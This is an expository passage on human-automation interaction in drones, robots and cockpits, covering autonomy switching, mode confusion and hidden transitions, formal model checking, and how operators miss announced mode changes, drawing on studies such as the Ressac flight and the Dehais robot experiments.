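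The schemes made very different demands on participants' time. In the second experiment, an object waited on average 163 time steps for a decision under adaptive autonomy, 550 under mixed initiative and 923 under adjustable autonomy, where participants also had to manage the searchers. The searchers covered almost 90 percent of the terrain under adaptive autonomy, compared with 63 percent under mixed initiative and less than 55 percent under adjustable autonomy. But under adaptive autonomy they found fewer missing people, because they searched in poorly chosen places. Wide coverage also turned up many distractions, since 400 of the 455 items in the simulation were unrelated to the missing people.

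Mixed initiative benefited because triggers started local searches without further orders, while participants could still direct searchers to likely places. Participants sometimes sent searchers on long journeys when others were free nearby. Hardin and Goodrich measured search results and workload, but did not test whether participants knew a group's level of autonomy, so their study doesn't show whether mixed initiative made mode confusion more or less common. The main trigger was the participant's own click, which she could at least notice.

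Other mission events occur without any action by the operator, such as a drop in battery charge or the expiry of a timer that starts when the radio link fails. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a military aircraft that activates all its defenses when a certain kind of attack run begins. They point out that planners have to foresee each event, and that such a trigger does not depend on whether the operator is coping.

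### Measuring the operator

Parasuraman and colleagues also report an experiment with a trigger that does take this into account. Participants supervised a drone and a ground robot in a simulated reconnaissance mission. They identified targets that the drone detected, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio messages, and watched a map for changes to its icons. In the manual condition, they did everything unaided. In the static condition, target-recognition software took over identifying targets at a preset point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. The researchers ran each condition with an easier and a harder version of the radio task.

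Participants noticed about the same number of map changes in every condition before the software could turn on. After that point, they noticed more with the software than without it, and the most in the adaptive condition. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units followed the same pattern. They rated their workload lower in both automated conditions than in the manual one. The article does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how reliable these differences are.

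These tests measured participants' awareness of the battlefield. The researchers did not ask them whether the target-recognition software was on, or whether they had expected it to come on. Participants would have had difficulty predicting this, because the trigger depended on how many changes they had missed, which they could not count. However, a wrong guess would have done little harm, because the software identified targets and did not steer either vehicle.

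A trigger can respond to workload and still be visible to the operator. In a study by Hilburn and colleagues that the article summarizes, military air traffic controllers used an aid that recommended descent paths. Their pupils and heart rates indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. A controller can see how heavy the traffic is, even without knowing the exact threshold.

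Software can also monitor the robot's performance, as Chiou and colleagues' switching software does. Parasuraman and colleagues estimate that measures of human performance take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, by which time the operator may have recovered and see no reason for the switch. Bodily signals are faster, but they had not yet been proven reliable in rugged field conditions when Parasuraman and colleagues' article appeared.

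### Responsiveness against predictability

A fixed rule is easy to remember but often triggers the change at the wrong time. If the third drone turns for home at 30 percent charge, it turns too early when it is 200 meters from base and perhaps too late when it is five kilometers away with a headwind. Software that calculates the charge needed for the flight home would let it search longer in the first case and bring it back safely in the second. But the operator could no longer predict the turn from the battery gauge. She would have to estimate distance and wind for each drone, or be shown the software's result.

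Parasuraman and colleagues describe a choice between unpredictability, if the system decides when to switch, and extra workload, if the operator does. They cite a 1994 warning by Billings and Woods that users may be unable to predict the behavior of a truly adaptive system. They also cite several simulation studies in which adaptive automation did not harm operators' situation awareness, but concede that practice may differ. Experimenters have measured the benefits of responsive triggers directly, but neither the search experiment nor the reconnaissance experiment measured how well people could predict a switch. Until someone measures this, it seems sensible to reserve the subtler triggers for functions where a surprise would do little harm, such as naming targets on a screen, and to use simple, visible ones for anything that moves a vehicle or fires a weapon.

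One way to ease the trade-off is to let the operator set the conditions for switching before the mission, as crews could with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopter pilots. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest that software should at first either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects, except for some safety responses, which could start without permission. Asking permission might work with three drones, but with 200 searchers it would bring back much of the workload that the automation was supposed to remove. An announcement requires less of the operator, but the software proceeds unless she objects, as in Patriot's automatic mode, so if she misses the message, the change happens without her knowledge.

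## How a hidden transition separates belief from fact

Suppose the operator misses the message that her third drone is turning for home. Two diagrams can show what has gone wrong. Both have a circle for each of the drone's modes and an arrow for each possible transition. The first has a marker on the drone's current mode, and the second has a marker on the mode she thinks it is in. As long as she knows what the drone is doing, the markers move together. When it turns for home, the drone's marker moves from "search" to "return", but hers stays on "search".

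A hidden transition changes the machine's mode but not the operator's belief about it, because she cannot see the change and nobody tells her about it. Nothing has to go wrong at that moment. In a small abstract example by Bredereke and Lankenau, the machine and the user's model of it diverge at the second input, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth, so the user has no evidence of the mistake until then.

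### The Ressac flight

ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, ran into a case like this by chance in July 2011, while testing planning software on an uncrewed helicopter called Ressac. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais reconstruct the flight in *What the heck is it doing?*. The plan had three phases, which were to fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. At each waypoint, the software started the next phase and sent a message to the ground station, where a pilot was following a procedure with the same phases. A safety pilot could take manual control at any time. About a dozen other people were checking the mission or doing other jobs.

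The safety pilot used a switch to cut off the automation and take over. The software could not read this switch, so it kept tracking the plan as if it were still flying the helicopter.

| Event | State of the software | State of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ressac sets off for alpha | Automatic flight, phase 1 | Automatic flight, phase 1 |
| It starts to rain and the safety pilot takes over | Automatic flight, phase 1 | Manual flight, procedure stopped in phase 1 |
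| While trying to land, he unintentionally flies over alpha | Automatic flight, phase 2 | Manual flight, procedure stopped in phase 1 |
| The software sends the message that Ressac has reached alpha | Automatic flight, phase 2 | No change, because the procedure has stopped |
| The rain ends and he hands control back | Automatic flight, phase 2 | Automatic flight, phase 1 |
| Ressac heads for beta | Automatic flight, phase 2 | Expects Ressac to head for alpha |

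The team began to panic. They took the helicopter's behavior for a malfunction, and none of them worked out what it was doing.

Pizziol and his coauthors call the change to phase 2 a hidden transition, although the software did send a message. Two years later they distinguished hidden transitions, which the machine does not announce, from "unseen" ones, which it announces but the person misses. The Ressac transition falls somewhere between the two, since they do not report whether anyone read the message. The software's record had also been wrong since the safety pilot took over. Its rules allowed a change of phase only in automatic flight. If it had been able to read the switch, it would presumably have stayed in phase 1, and Ressac would have done what everyone expected.

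Pizziol and colleagues define a conflict as two agents taking actions that would lead to different states, when the difference matters for safety or the mission. They distinguish three kinds. In a logical conflict, the agents have contradictory goals, as when an aircraft is at 4,000 feet and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000. In a physical conflict, the agents' goals are independent but incompatible because both require the same limited resource. For example, one agent wants a fast climb and the other a tight turn, but the engines cannot supply enough thrust for both. In a knowledge conflict, the agents want the same thing but have different information. For example, both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one has information that the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other that it is at 4,000, so one descends and the other climbs. The Ressac flight was a knowledge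 conflict, because the team and the software were trying to carry out the same plan.

### The MD-88 altitude capture

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) recounts a similar case from a NASA study in an airliner simulator. The crew of an MD-88 were at 2,100 feet and had clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. He began the climb in vertical speed mode, and at 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that holds airspeed instead.

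Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to switch by itself to a leveling-off mode. This switch also disarmed altitude capture, which was not needed while the leveling-off mode stayed on. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with altitude capture still disarmed, so it would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," although altitude capture had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

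The only sign that altitude capture was off was a blank window where the display had shown "ALT". Nobody could have read the display in a tenth of a second, but the captain had at least ten more seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

### A transition that can never fire

Pizziol and his coauthors modeled both cases as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of circles, called places, and bars, called transitions, connected by arrows. A token in a place means that a condition, such as "phase 1", holds. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow to that transition has a token and the right event occurs. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition's arrows lead to.

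The simplest Petri net has two places for the machine's state, S1 and S2, and two matching places for the operator's belief about that state. In a good design, the only way from S1 to S2 is a joint transition, which moves both tokens at once. A bad design also has a hidden transition that moves only the machine's token. After it fires, the machine's token is in S2 but the operator's is still in S1. The joint transition needs a token in both S1 places, so it can never fire again and is called dead.

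A program can search for dead transitions without information about what the places mean. Searching for contradictions instead, such as "phase 1" on one side and "phase 2" on the other, would require someone to list every possible contradiction beforehand. In the Ressac net, the team's side is stuck because it can move to phase 2 only on receiving the message about alpha, and the software will not send that message again. In the MD-88 net, reaching 5,000 feet should switch the autopilot to altitude hold, but that transition requires either armed altitude capture or the leveling-off mode, and the captain's last input had left neither in effect.

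There are two ways to repair such a design. One is to require a person to confirm each change before the machine makes it. Ressac would then have waited for someone on the ground to confirm phase 2. This is not always possible, because an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft exceeds the speeds it can handle, and a drone with an almost empty battery cannot wait for an answer.

The other repair is to announce the change, so that in the net the machine's transition also moves the operator's token. But a human operator may miss or misread the announcement because of where their attention is or how the display is designed. Pizziol and his coauthors represent this with a "pseudo-firing", after which the operator's token may be in either place.

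Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais later tested whether dead transitions mislead people in practice (*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, 2014). They designed an autopilot, found three automatic changes that could leave a transition dead, and had ten light-aircraft pilots fly it in a simulator. The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment and had just had an hour of training, in which they practiced recovering from all three situations.

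| Automatic change | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to maximum speed, the autopilot climbs when the pilot has leveled off to avoid traffic | 9 | 1 |
| The aircraft exceeds maximum speed and the autopilot disconnects | 10 | 7 |
| Close to maximum speed, the autopilot levels off during a descent | 9 | 1 |

Only one pilot said afterwards that he had understood the third situation. The others, like the Ressac team, thought the autopilot had failed. The Petri net treated all three changes alike, but the pilots handled the disconnection much better than the other two. A dead transition therefore shows where people can be misled, but not how likely this is. All the pilots met the situations in the same order, and the first came during the busy climb after takeoff, so workload may explain some of the difference. Pizziol and colleagues also note that their method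 may not find every conflict.

### Combining a machine model with a user model

In these Petri nets, the operator is assumed to understand every mode and to go wrong only by missing a change. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann dropped this assumption. They represented the user's understanding of the machine in a separate diagram, which could be simpler than the machine's or wrong. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Degani and Heymann then combined the two diagrams and searched the result for states that indicate mode confusion.

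Each state of the composite diagram pairs the machine's state with the state the user expects, such as "machine returning, user expects searching". That pair is an error state because the two contradict each other. In a blocking state, the machine can make a transition that is missing from the user's diagram. In an augmenting state, the user's diagram includes a transition that the machine cannot make. The drone operator would be in an augmenting state if she thought that pushing the joystick would cancel the return, but it had no effect.

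Even a user with a perfect model of a system may be unable to predict what it will do. In analyzing Degani's cruise control, Andre and Degani show that the switches look the same whether the system is merely on or has a stored speed that the driver is overriding with the gas pedal. A driver who has forgotten whether he set a speed therefore cannot predict what the car will do when he lifts his foot. Andre and Degani call such a system non-deterministic and argue that the display should make it unnecessary for the driver to remember.

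In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues find the same problem in an airliner model that had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Several automatic systems could lower the aircraft's nose by moving the stabilizer, a surface at the tail. Pulling back on the control column stopped this movement if the autopilot was causing it, but not if a system called MCAS was, because the designers had disabled the cutoff for MCAS. The pilots might not know which system was responsible, so they could not predict what pulling back would do. Barshi and colleagues argue that formal models could have exposed this gap during design, though such gaps are easier to find after an accident. They also say the pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated. On the first flight to crash, a false stall warning was shaking the captain's controls from takeoff.

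### Letting a computer search for surprises

Comparing two diagrams by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss an unanticipated sequence of events. Rushby applied model checking to the MD-88 case, using a program that explores every state a model can reach and reports any that break a stated condition.

The program, called Murφ, needed three inputs. One was a model of the autopilot with two variables: the pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether altitude capture is armed. Another was a model of the pilot with a single variable, which records whether the pilot expects the climb to stop at the chosen altitude. It leaves out the leveling-off mode, since a pilot could reasonably regard that as a detail of how altitude capture works. The last input was a condition for the two models to agree:

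*pilot expects a limit* ⇔ (*capture is armed* ∨ *pitch mode is leveling-off*)

Under this condition, the pilot should expect the climb to stop if and only if altitude capture is armed or the autopilot is already leveling off. Rushby also wrote rules for what the pilot can do and for what happens as the aircraft approaches and reaches the altitude. Murφ tried these rules in different orders until it reached a state that broke the condition, then output the sequence of events that led there. The search took 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time.

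| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Leveling-off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. When the autopilot starts leveling off, the pilot's expectation is still correct, because the aircraft will stop at the right height if nobody touches the controls. The automatic change causes problems by altering the effect of the pilot's next action.

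Leveson and Palmer had earlier proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby added this repair to the model, Murφ found that selecting altitude hold partway through the climb would now disarm capture, which the pilot would not expect. He corrected this surprise and found another, in which pressing the capture button again during leveling-off would disarm capture but the aircraft would level off anyway. He then made the button inactive in that mode, and Murφ searched all seven remaining states without finding an error. Each change took only minutes to test. But Rushby did not know how closely his model matched the real autopilot, so the result does not show that this repair would work on an MD-88.

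He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any time. Murφ then found many errors, which disappeared when he added a light showing whether capture was armed, had the pilot check it before every action, and required agreement only after the pilot had acted. This shows that the light gives enough information to a pilot who always checks it, but experiments would be needed to find out whether real pilots do.

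### A definition tested on a wheelchair

The two models need not agree exactly. An operator who knows only that her drone will turn for home between 25 and 35 percent charge has a vaguer model than the software's, but she will not be surprised when it turns at 30. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore require only that the machine, as the user perceives it, be a refinement of what the user expects. It must do everything the user's model requires and nothing that model rules out.

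Write *P* for the perceived behavior and *E* for the expected behavior. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse after it. *P* refines *E* if

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*E*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*E*).

If either part is false, an automation surprise occurs. Bredereke and Lankenau call it a mode confusion if it still occurs after they remove everything irrelevant to safety from both descriptions. Because *P* is the perceived behavior, the definition covers people who understand a machine perfectly but cannot see what it is reacting to. Besides faulty observation, Bredereke and Lankenau list three causes of mode confusion: wrong knowledge of the machine, a wrong idea of which parts matter for safety, and mistakes in applying a correct model, such as lapses of memory.

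This approach was tested on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Bremen. The user steers with a joystick, but software brakes for obstacles or steers around them, then returns to the original direction. The researchers found one problem while they were still writing the model. In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outward and can hit something behind the user's head. The software reacts to this obstacle, but the user cannot see it, so the wheelchair seems to brake for no reason. The researchers suggested adding a light to show when obstacle avoidance is active.

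The model checker found two more mode confusions. One arose because people feel the joystick at once but take longer to sense the wheelchair's motion, so they can give a second command before noticing the effect of the first. This matters little at 6 kilometers per hour. The other arose from a false belief that the wheels always straighten when the wheelchair stops. A user who believes this may not turn the wheels before setting off, and may then be unable to steer around a nearby obstacle. Lankenau himself held this belief, even though he knew the wheelchair well and had seen its source code.

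### Limits of the models

Lankenau was also the only user whose mental model they checked. After they corrected it, the program found no further confusion, but this result applies only to him, and only as long as he remembers the corrected model. Rushby answers this kind of objection by saying that he is looking for bad designs, so any plausible mental model will do. If a reasonable simplification leads to a surprise, the design deserves another look. That is convincing when the search finds a problem, but when it finds none, another user with a different misunderstanding could still be surprised.

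One approach checks only whether the machine gives its user enough information. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, looked for ambiguities in the specification of a system for drivers. They found 23 transitions that violated determinism and 52 that broke at least one of their rules for communicating the system's state to the driver. This kind of check can reveal that a display is inadequate, but it can't detect whether drivers misunderstand an adequate display.

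More recently, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to derive the human model instead of assuming it. They start from ACT-R, a psychological theory implemented as software that simulates perception, memory and decisions in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning program gives the simulated driver sequences of inputs, records the responses and builds a small state diagram that reproduces them. It then tests the diagram on random sequences and corrects it wherever the simulated driver responds differently. Another program treats driving as a game between the automation and this diagram, and looks for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the diagram allows the human to do. If none exists, the designers can refine the human model or give the automation more ways to intervene.

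The guarantee holds only for people who behave as the diagram predicts. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that a finite diagram cannot capture everything ACT-R can do. They propose testing each strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the diagram, but they had not yet done this in their case study. Relying on ACT-R also means assuming that people behave as it predicts, though that assumption is better tested than a single user's account.

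Another approach is to check the psychological model directly. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three small models of human thinking into input for the model checker nuXmv. In one, a simulated person who is hungry, thirsty or both decides whether to eat or drink. They translated the models by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, and did not run the automated verification. They also left out learning and the randomness of memory. This simplified the models, but an operator's lapses are hard to represent without imperfect memory.

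The number of states is a separate problem. If a drone has 24 combinations of modes and its operator might believe it is in any of them, there are 576 pairs of actual and believed modes to check. With three such drones, there are about 191 million combinations of these pairs. In 2002 Rushby described checking tens of millions of states as routine, and some methods can handle far more, but a model with exact speeds, distances and times soon becomes too large. Bredereke and Lankenau could not check their detailed wheelchair model. They replaced a range of speeds from −42 to 84 centimeters per second with three values (standstill, slow and fast), which left about 100,000 states. This simplification is safe only if no confusion depends on the details left out.

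All these methods also need a machine with distinct states, which a controller trained by machine learning may not have. A neural network trained to fly a drone between trees might slow down, circle or back away without any variable that records which of these it is doing. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a 2025 project that automatically translated software agents with a learning component into nuXmv to check their safety, but those agents also had explicit rules that the model checker could use. For neural networks, researchers can learn an approximate state diagram from behavior, much as Hajnorouzi and colleagues did for the simulated driver. If a behavior never appeared while they were learning the diagram, the model checker cannot detect that it will surprise the operator.

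## Why operators miss changes that are announced

A busy operator may still miss an announcement that repairs a Petri net model. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested how easily this happens, using a real ground robot that drove away when its battery ran low.

### The robot that left for home

The 23 participants worked for French aerospace institutes. They sat in a closed room with no view of the robot and supervised it on a 24-inch screen. Video from the robot's camera filled the top of the screen, and the rest showed a map, a battery gauge, a panel naming the current mission phase, and a mode annunciator naming the active mode. In "supervised" mode, the robot drove itself between waypoints. Moving the joystick overrode the software, but only until the participant let go.

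The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and scanned for a target. After a message prompted them to take over, the participant had to steer the robot to within 1.5 meters of the target to read a short message on each side of it. During this task, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, which switched the robot to supervised mode and sent it back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery" below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission panel changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

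The participants had learned what these signs meant in training, where the experimenters also told them to let the robot go home and had them practice the situation once. Even so, eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behavior had surprised them and that they had seen none of the three signs. The other four quickly noticed the failure and let the robot go.

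The remaining 11 participants got help that was meant to break their concentration on the video. When the battery event began, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behavior then replaced it for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for three more. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and ten let the robot return. The eleventh carried on until the experiment ended 50 seconds later because they thought there was enough charge left, not because they were confused about the mode.

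*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes 13 people who carried out the same mission without this help. Nine persisted with the target, and the eye tracker showed that none of them looked at the battery icon after the event. The other four all looked at it.

The second paper reports the same result, but probably from mostly the same people. Neither paper mentions an overlap, but in both, exactly four unaided participants let the robot go, and the ages in the second paper match those of the first control group with one 23-year-old added. The average number of screen areas that participants looked at is also consistent with an overlap. The spread in their years of education is not, so this is uncertain, but it seems safer to count the two papers as one experiment.

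| After the battery event | Control group, 2011 (12 people) | Video removed, 2011 (11) | Persisted, 2012 (9) | Let the robot go, 2012 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level, in beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% | 95% | 82% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

The people who got help resembled the four who understood the situation without it, both in heart rate and in the number of areas they looked at. This suggests that understanding the situation was partly responsible for the calmer heart rates and wider gaze. Someone who has decided to let the robot go no longer has to steer it and can look around the screen.

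### How a surprise can hide its own explanation

Attentional tunneling means focusing so closely on one task or display that you miss alarms elsewhere. It can both result from and prolong an authority conflict, in which a person and a machine try to control the same thing for different purposes. Whenever a participant released the joystick, the robot rolled away from the target. The participant didn't know why, took over again, and concentrated harder on the video to steer the robot back. The explanation was on the same screen, but anyone who didn't look at it would be just as surprised the next time.

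In their 2012 paper, Dehais and colleagues attribute the narrowing to stress. They point out that heart rates rose and people looked around less after the battery event, though the video was no harder to interpret. They also suggest that people find it harder to drop a goal the longer they have pursued it.

However, participants had been spending more and more time on the video since the mission began, before any conflict. Concentration on the target may be enough to explain why they missed the word that flashed twice. The conflict better explains why they did not find the orange icon during the next 50 seconds. Separating the two causes would have required a group whose battery ran low without the robot driving off.

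The four people who noticed the failure had looked at more of the screen during the earlier phases and had lower heart rates while searching for the target. Some people may therefore be less prone to tunneling than others, though four are too few to establish this.

The drone operator would be in much the same position as these participants if the drone she was flying under the trees turned for home. If the third drone turned instead, the message would concern a vehicle she was not watching, though she would not be struggling with it for control.

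### How often pilots look at the mode display

Airline pilots miss many mode changes, even though they have far more training than the robot's operators and most mode changes in a cockpit do not start a struggle for control. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) summarizes two simulator experiments that recorded where pilots looked after the mode changed.

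In an experiment by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A green box appeared around each new mode for ten seconds. The researchers counted a change as missed if the pilot did not look at it within 20 seconds.

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic, and expected from what the aircraft was doing | 31% |
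| Automatic, and less expected | 40% |

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) had six crews fly a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice. They had usable eye-tracking data for 418 mode changes, and the pilots did not look at 40 percent of these within 20 seconds.

A pilot who does not look directly at the display may still know the mode. Pilots who have just pressed a button usually know what they selected, but not whether the system accepted it. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that pilots notice some changes in their peripheral vision. Unexpected automatic changes are the most worrying because pilots have little besides the display to alert them.

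Wickens's model helps explain why the mode display gets so little attention. It predicts where people look from four factors: how conspicuous something is, how often it changes, how much effort it takes to look there, and how much it matters to the task. A mode annunciation changes far less often than airspeed or altitude. It matters greatly when the mode is wrong, but a pilot who believes the mode is right has little reason to check. In the studies of automatic approaches that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots spent only 2 to 5 percent of their looking time on the mode display. The figure was 16 percent in one study when pilots had to abandon a landing, so they evidently do look when they expect the modes to change.

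Even pilots who look at the annunciations learn little about what the aircraft will do next, according to NLR's *VINTHEC II Final Technical Report* (2003), on a European project about crews' awareness in the cockpit. They have to know which question to ask before they can find the answer on the display.

These figures come from a small number of pilots in simulators. Two decades later, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) still found only limited data on how pilots divide their attention and how well their monitoring works.

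### Looking without understanding

Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens also tested whether pilots who looked at a mode understood it. Three times during each flight, they made the display show a mode that was wrong for that stage of the flight and left it there for several minutes. Two of these false modes concerned pitch and one concerned the autothrottle (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). The 20 pilots looked at 31 of the 60 false modes and called out only one as wrong.

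The same flight included a real mode problem. A change of altitude during cruise left the aircraft in a version of vertical navigation that would not start the descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots selected the correct version in time. Of the other 16, at least nine looked at the mode and did not change it. Many pilots were then surprised that the aircraft stayed level, much like the 737 crew at 29,000 feet.

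Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a pilot may look at a mode display and learn little from it. His eyes may rest on the display while he thinks about his vacation or listens to the radio. People concentrating on one thing can also fail to see another in the same place. In a well-known experiment, almost half the viewers following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. Finally, a pilot may read the mode correctly but not know what the aircraft will do in it, and a brighter label would not solve that problem.

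In the robot experiment, by contrast, participants knew what a low battery meant but did not see the sign of it. Eye tracking can show that someone missed an announcement, but not whether someone who saw it understood it.

### Warnings that people are watching for

Visual warnings can work well when people have little else to do. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) analyzed how 21 novices supervised three or six simulated robots. Each robot was supposed to follow a path on a map, but every five seconds one began to veer off. Unless the participant steered it back within six seconds, it then either stopped or corrected itself. In half the trials, a list beside the map showed an orange warning icon for any robot that had left its path. In the other half, participants had to spot the deviation on the map.

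With six robots, participants reacted about two seconds sooner when they had the warnings. The median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to zero. With three robots, the warnings sped up reactions by about one second and made no significant difference to the number of stops.

The warnings also had a drawback. More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back, not to monitor them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while attending to a warning. This evidence comes from interviews rather than eye tracking, but it suggests that people can fixate on a list of warnings. Several participants proposed putting the warnings on the map.

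The participants' only job was to look for robots in trouble, and each trial lasted only two and a half minutes. The people steering the ground robot had a target to read, and most missed three visual signs. A drone operator flying by hand is more like the people steering the ground robot. Some of her warnings will also be false, unlike those in the simulation, and she may learn to ignore them.

### Sound, touch and spoken callouts

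Operators can hear an alarm wherever they are looking, but they can still miss it when their attention is fixed on something else. Mumaw and Billman mention crashes in which a pilot, probably disoriented, kept pushing the aircraft's nose down during a spoken "terrain, terrain" warning, in some cases for as long as ten seconds. These crashes show that a spoken alarm can fail, not that it usually does, because accident records leave out the many occasions when such a warning worked. Dehais and colleagues also cite simulator experiments in which pilots neglected both audible and visual alarms, and warn that several alarms at once can confuse people.

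A vibrating joystick would alert an operator who is steering by hand, even if her eyes and ears were busy. But a vibration carries very little information, so she would still have to find out which of three drones had changed mode, and why.

At airlines, a pilot who notices a mode change is supposed to check it on the display and then call it out, so that both pilots know. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker counted 521 mode changes in 12 simulated flights but only 146 callouts. The pilot had looked at the mode display first in just 32 of those callouts.

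Pilots who call out a mode without looking at the display are presumably saying what they expect it to be. This can still help, because a colleague who hears "level change" may realize that the aircraft is in a different mode. But it does not correct the speaker's belief, and it may mislead the colleague. Pilots also can only call out a change they noticed or expected, and none of the pilots of Asiana 214 had seen the switch to hold mode. An operator working alone has nobody to check what she says, though saying it might make her look at the display.

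### Asking for consent

If a drone needs the operator's approval to change mode and she misses the request, it stays in its old mode, so her belief about which mode it is in remains correct.

But if the ground robot had asked for permission in a corner of the screen, the eight people who missed the other signs would probably have missed the request too and kept reading the target until the battery was empty. A designer could make the robot leave anyway after a time limit, but the operator would still be surprised, only a little later.

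Operators who consent to a mode change don't necessarily understand it either. The nine pilots who looked at the wrong version of vertical navigation and did not change it would probably have approved it if the computer had asked. A useful request would have to name the mode and state the consequence, such as "the aircraft will not descend".

### Removing what the operator is looking at

Dehais and colleagues argue that an ordinary alarm, which adds information to a display, helps only if people can detach their attention from what they are doing. They rely on a theory by Posner and Dehaene in which people shift attention by disengaging from one thing, moving to another, and engaging with it. Stress may make it harder to disengage. Removing the video was meant to disengage the operator's attention for them.

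The best evidence for this idea comes from the one second before the explanation appeared, when nine of the 11 participants looked away from the empty space where the video had been. Five looked first at the battery gauge, three at the mission panel and one at the map. Losing the video therefore seems to have made them look elsewhere, although the robot had also stopped and the usual three signs had just appeared.

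It is less clear whether the blank second was necessary for the good decisions that followed. The participants who got help also saw a written explanation where they had been looking, and they did not have to struggle with a moving robot while they read it. No group saw the explanation laid over the video without the video first disappearing. If that worked as well, designers could put messages where the operator is already looking without blanking the video. Each participant faced only one battery failure, so the results do not show whether the method would still work after people had seen it several times.

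Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight simulator experiment in which 13 pilots received a similar intervention. Two of them knowingly continued a dangerous landing. Like the participant who thought the robot had enough charge, they understood the situation but did not do what the designers wanted.

Blanking a display can also be dangerous. Dehais and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and there is a serious threat such as a collision. They suggest that an eye tracker could detect tunneling and determine when and where to remove information. In *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting*, Schwerd explores a related cockpit support system that uses the crew's gaze to estimate what they are aware of. Its estimates could still be wrong, because pilots can look at information without understanding it, as the false modes in the 747 simulator show.

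The ground robot could safely stand still during the seven-second intervention. A fixed-wing drone flying at 15 meters per second would travel 60 meters during the four seconds without video, possibly while the operator was steering around an obstacle.

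## When operator and machine take control from each other

Each time the operators let go of the joystick, the low-battery robot's software started driving it toward base again, and they had to take back control. How long such a conflict lasts depends largely on how much authority the designers gave the operators and the software.

### Three degrees of authority

Tessier and Dehais grade an agent's authority over a resource by what it can do when another agent uses the same resource. An agent with access can use the resource but has to wait if the other agent has it. An agent with pre-emptability can take the resource from the other agent whenever it needs to. If an agent has a control guarantee, the other agent cannot take the resource from it.

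Suppose that the resource is the steering of one drone, and the two agents are its operator and its software.

| Operator | Software | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whoever is steering continues until they release the drone |
| Pre-emptability | Access | She can take the drone at any time, and the software has to wait until she lets go |
| Access | Pre-emptability | The software can take the drone at any time, and she has to wait |
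| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take the drone from the other, any number of times |
| Control guarantee | None | The software cannot steer, even when she isn't steering either |
| None | Control guarantee | Her joystick does nothing, even when the software isn't steering |

Tessier and Dehais call the pairing in the top row "cooperation" and regard all the others as potential conflicts. Cooperation can also be dangerous, because the operator can only watch if the software is flying toward a cable that its sensors cannot detect.

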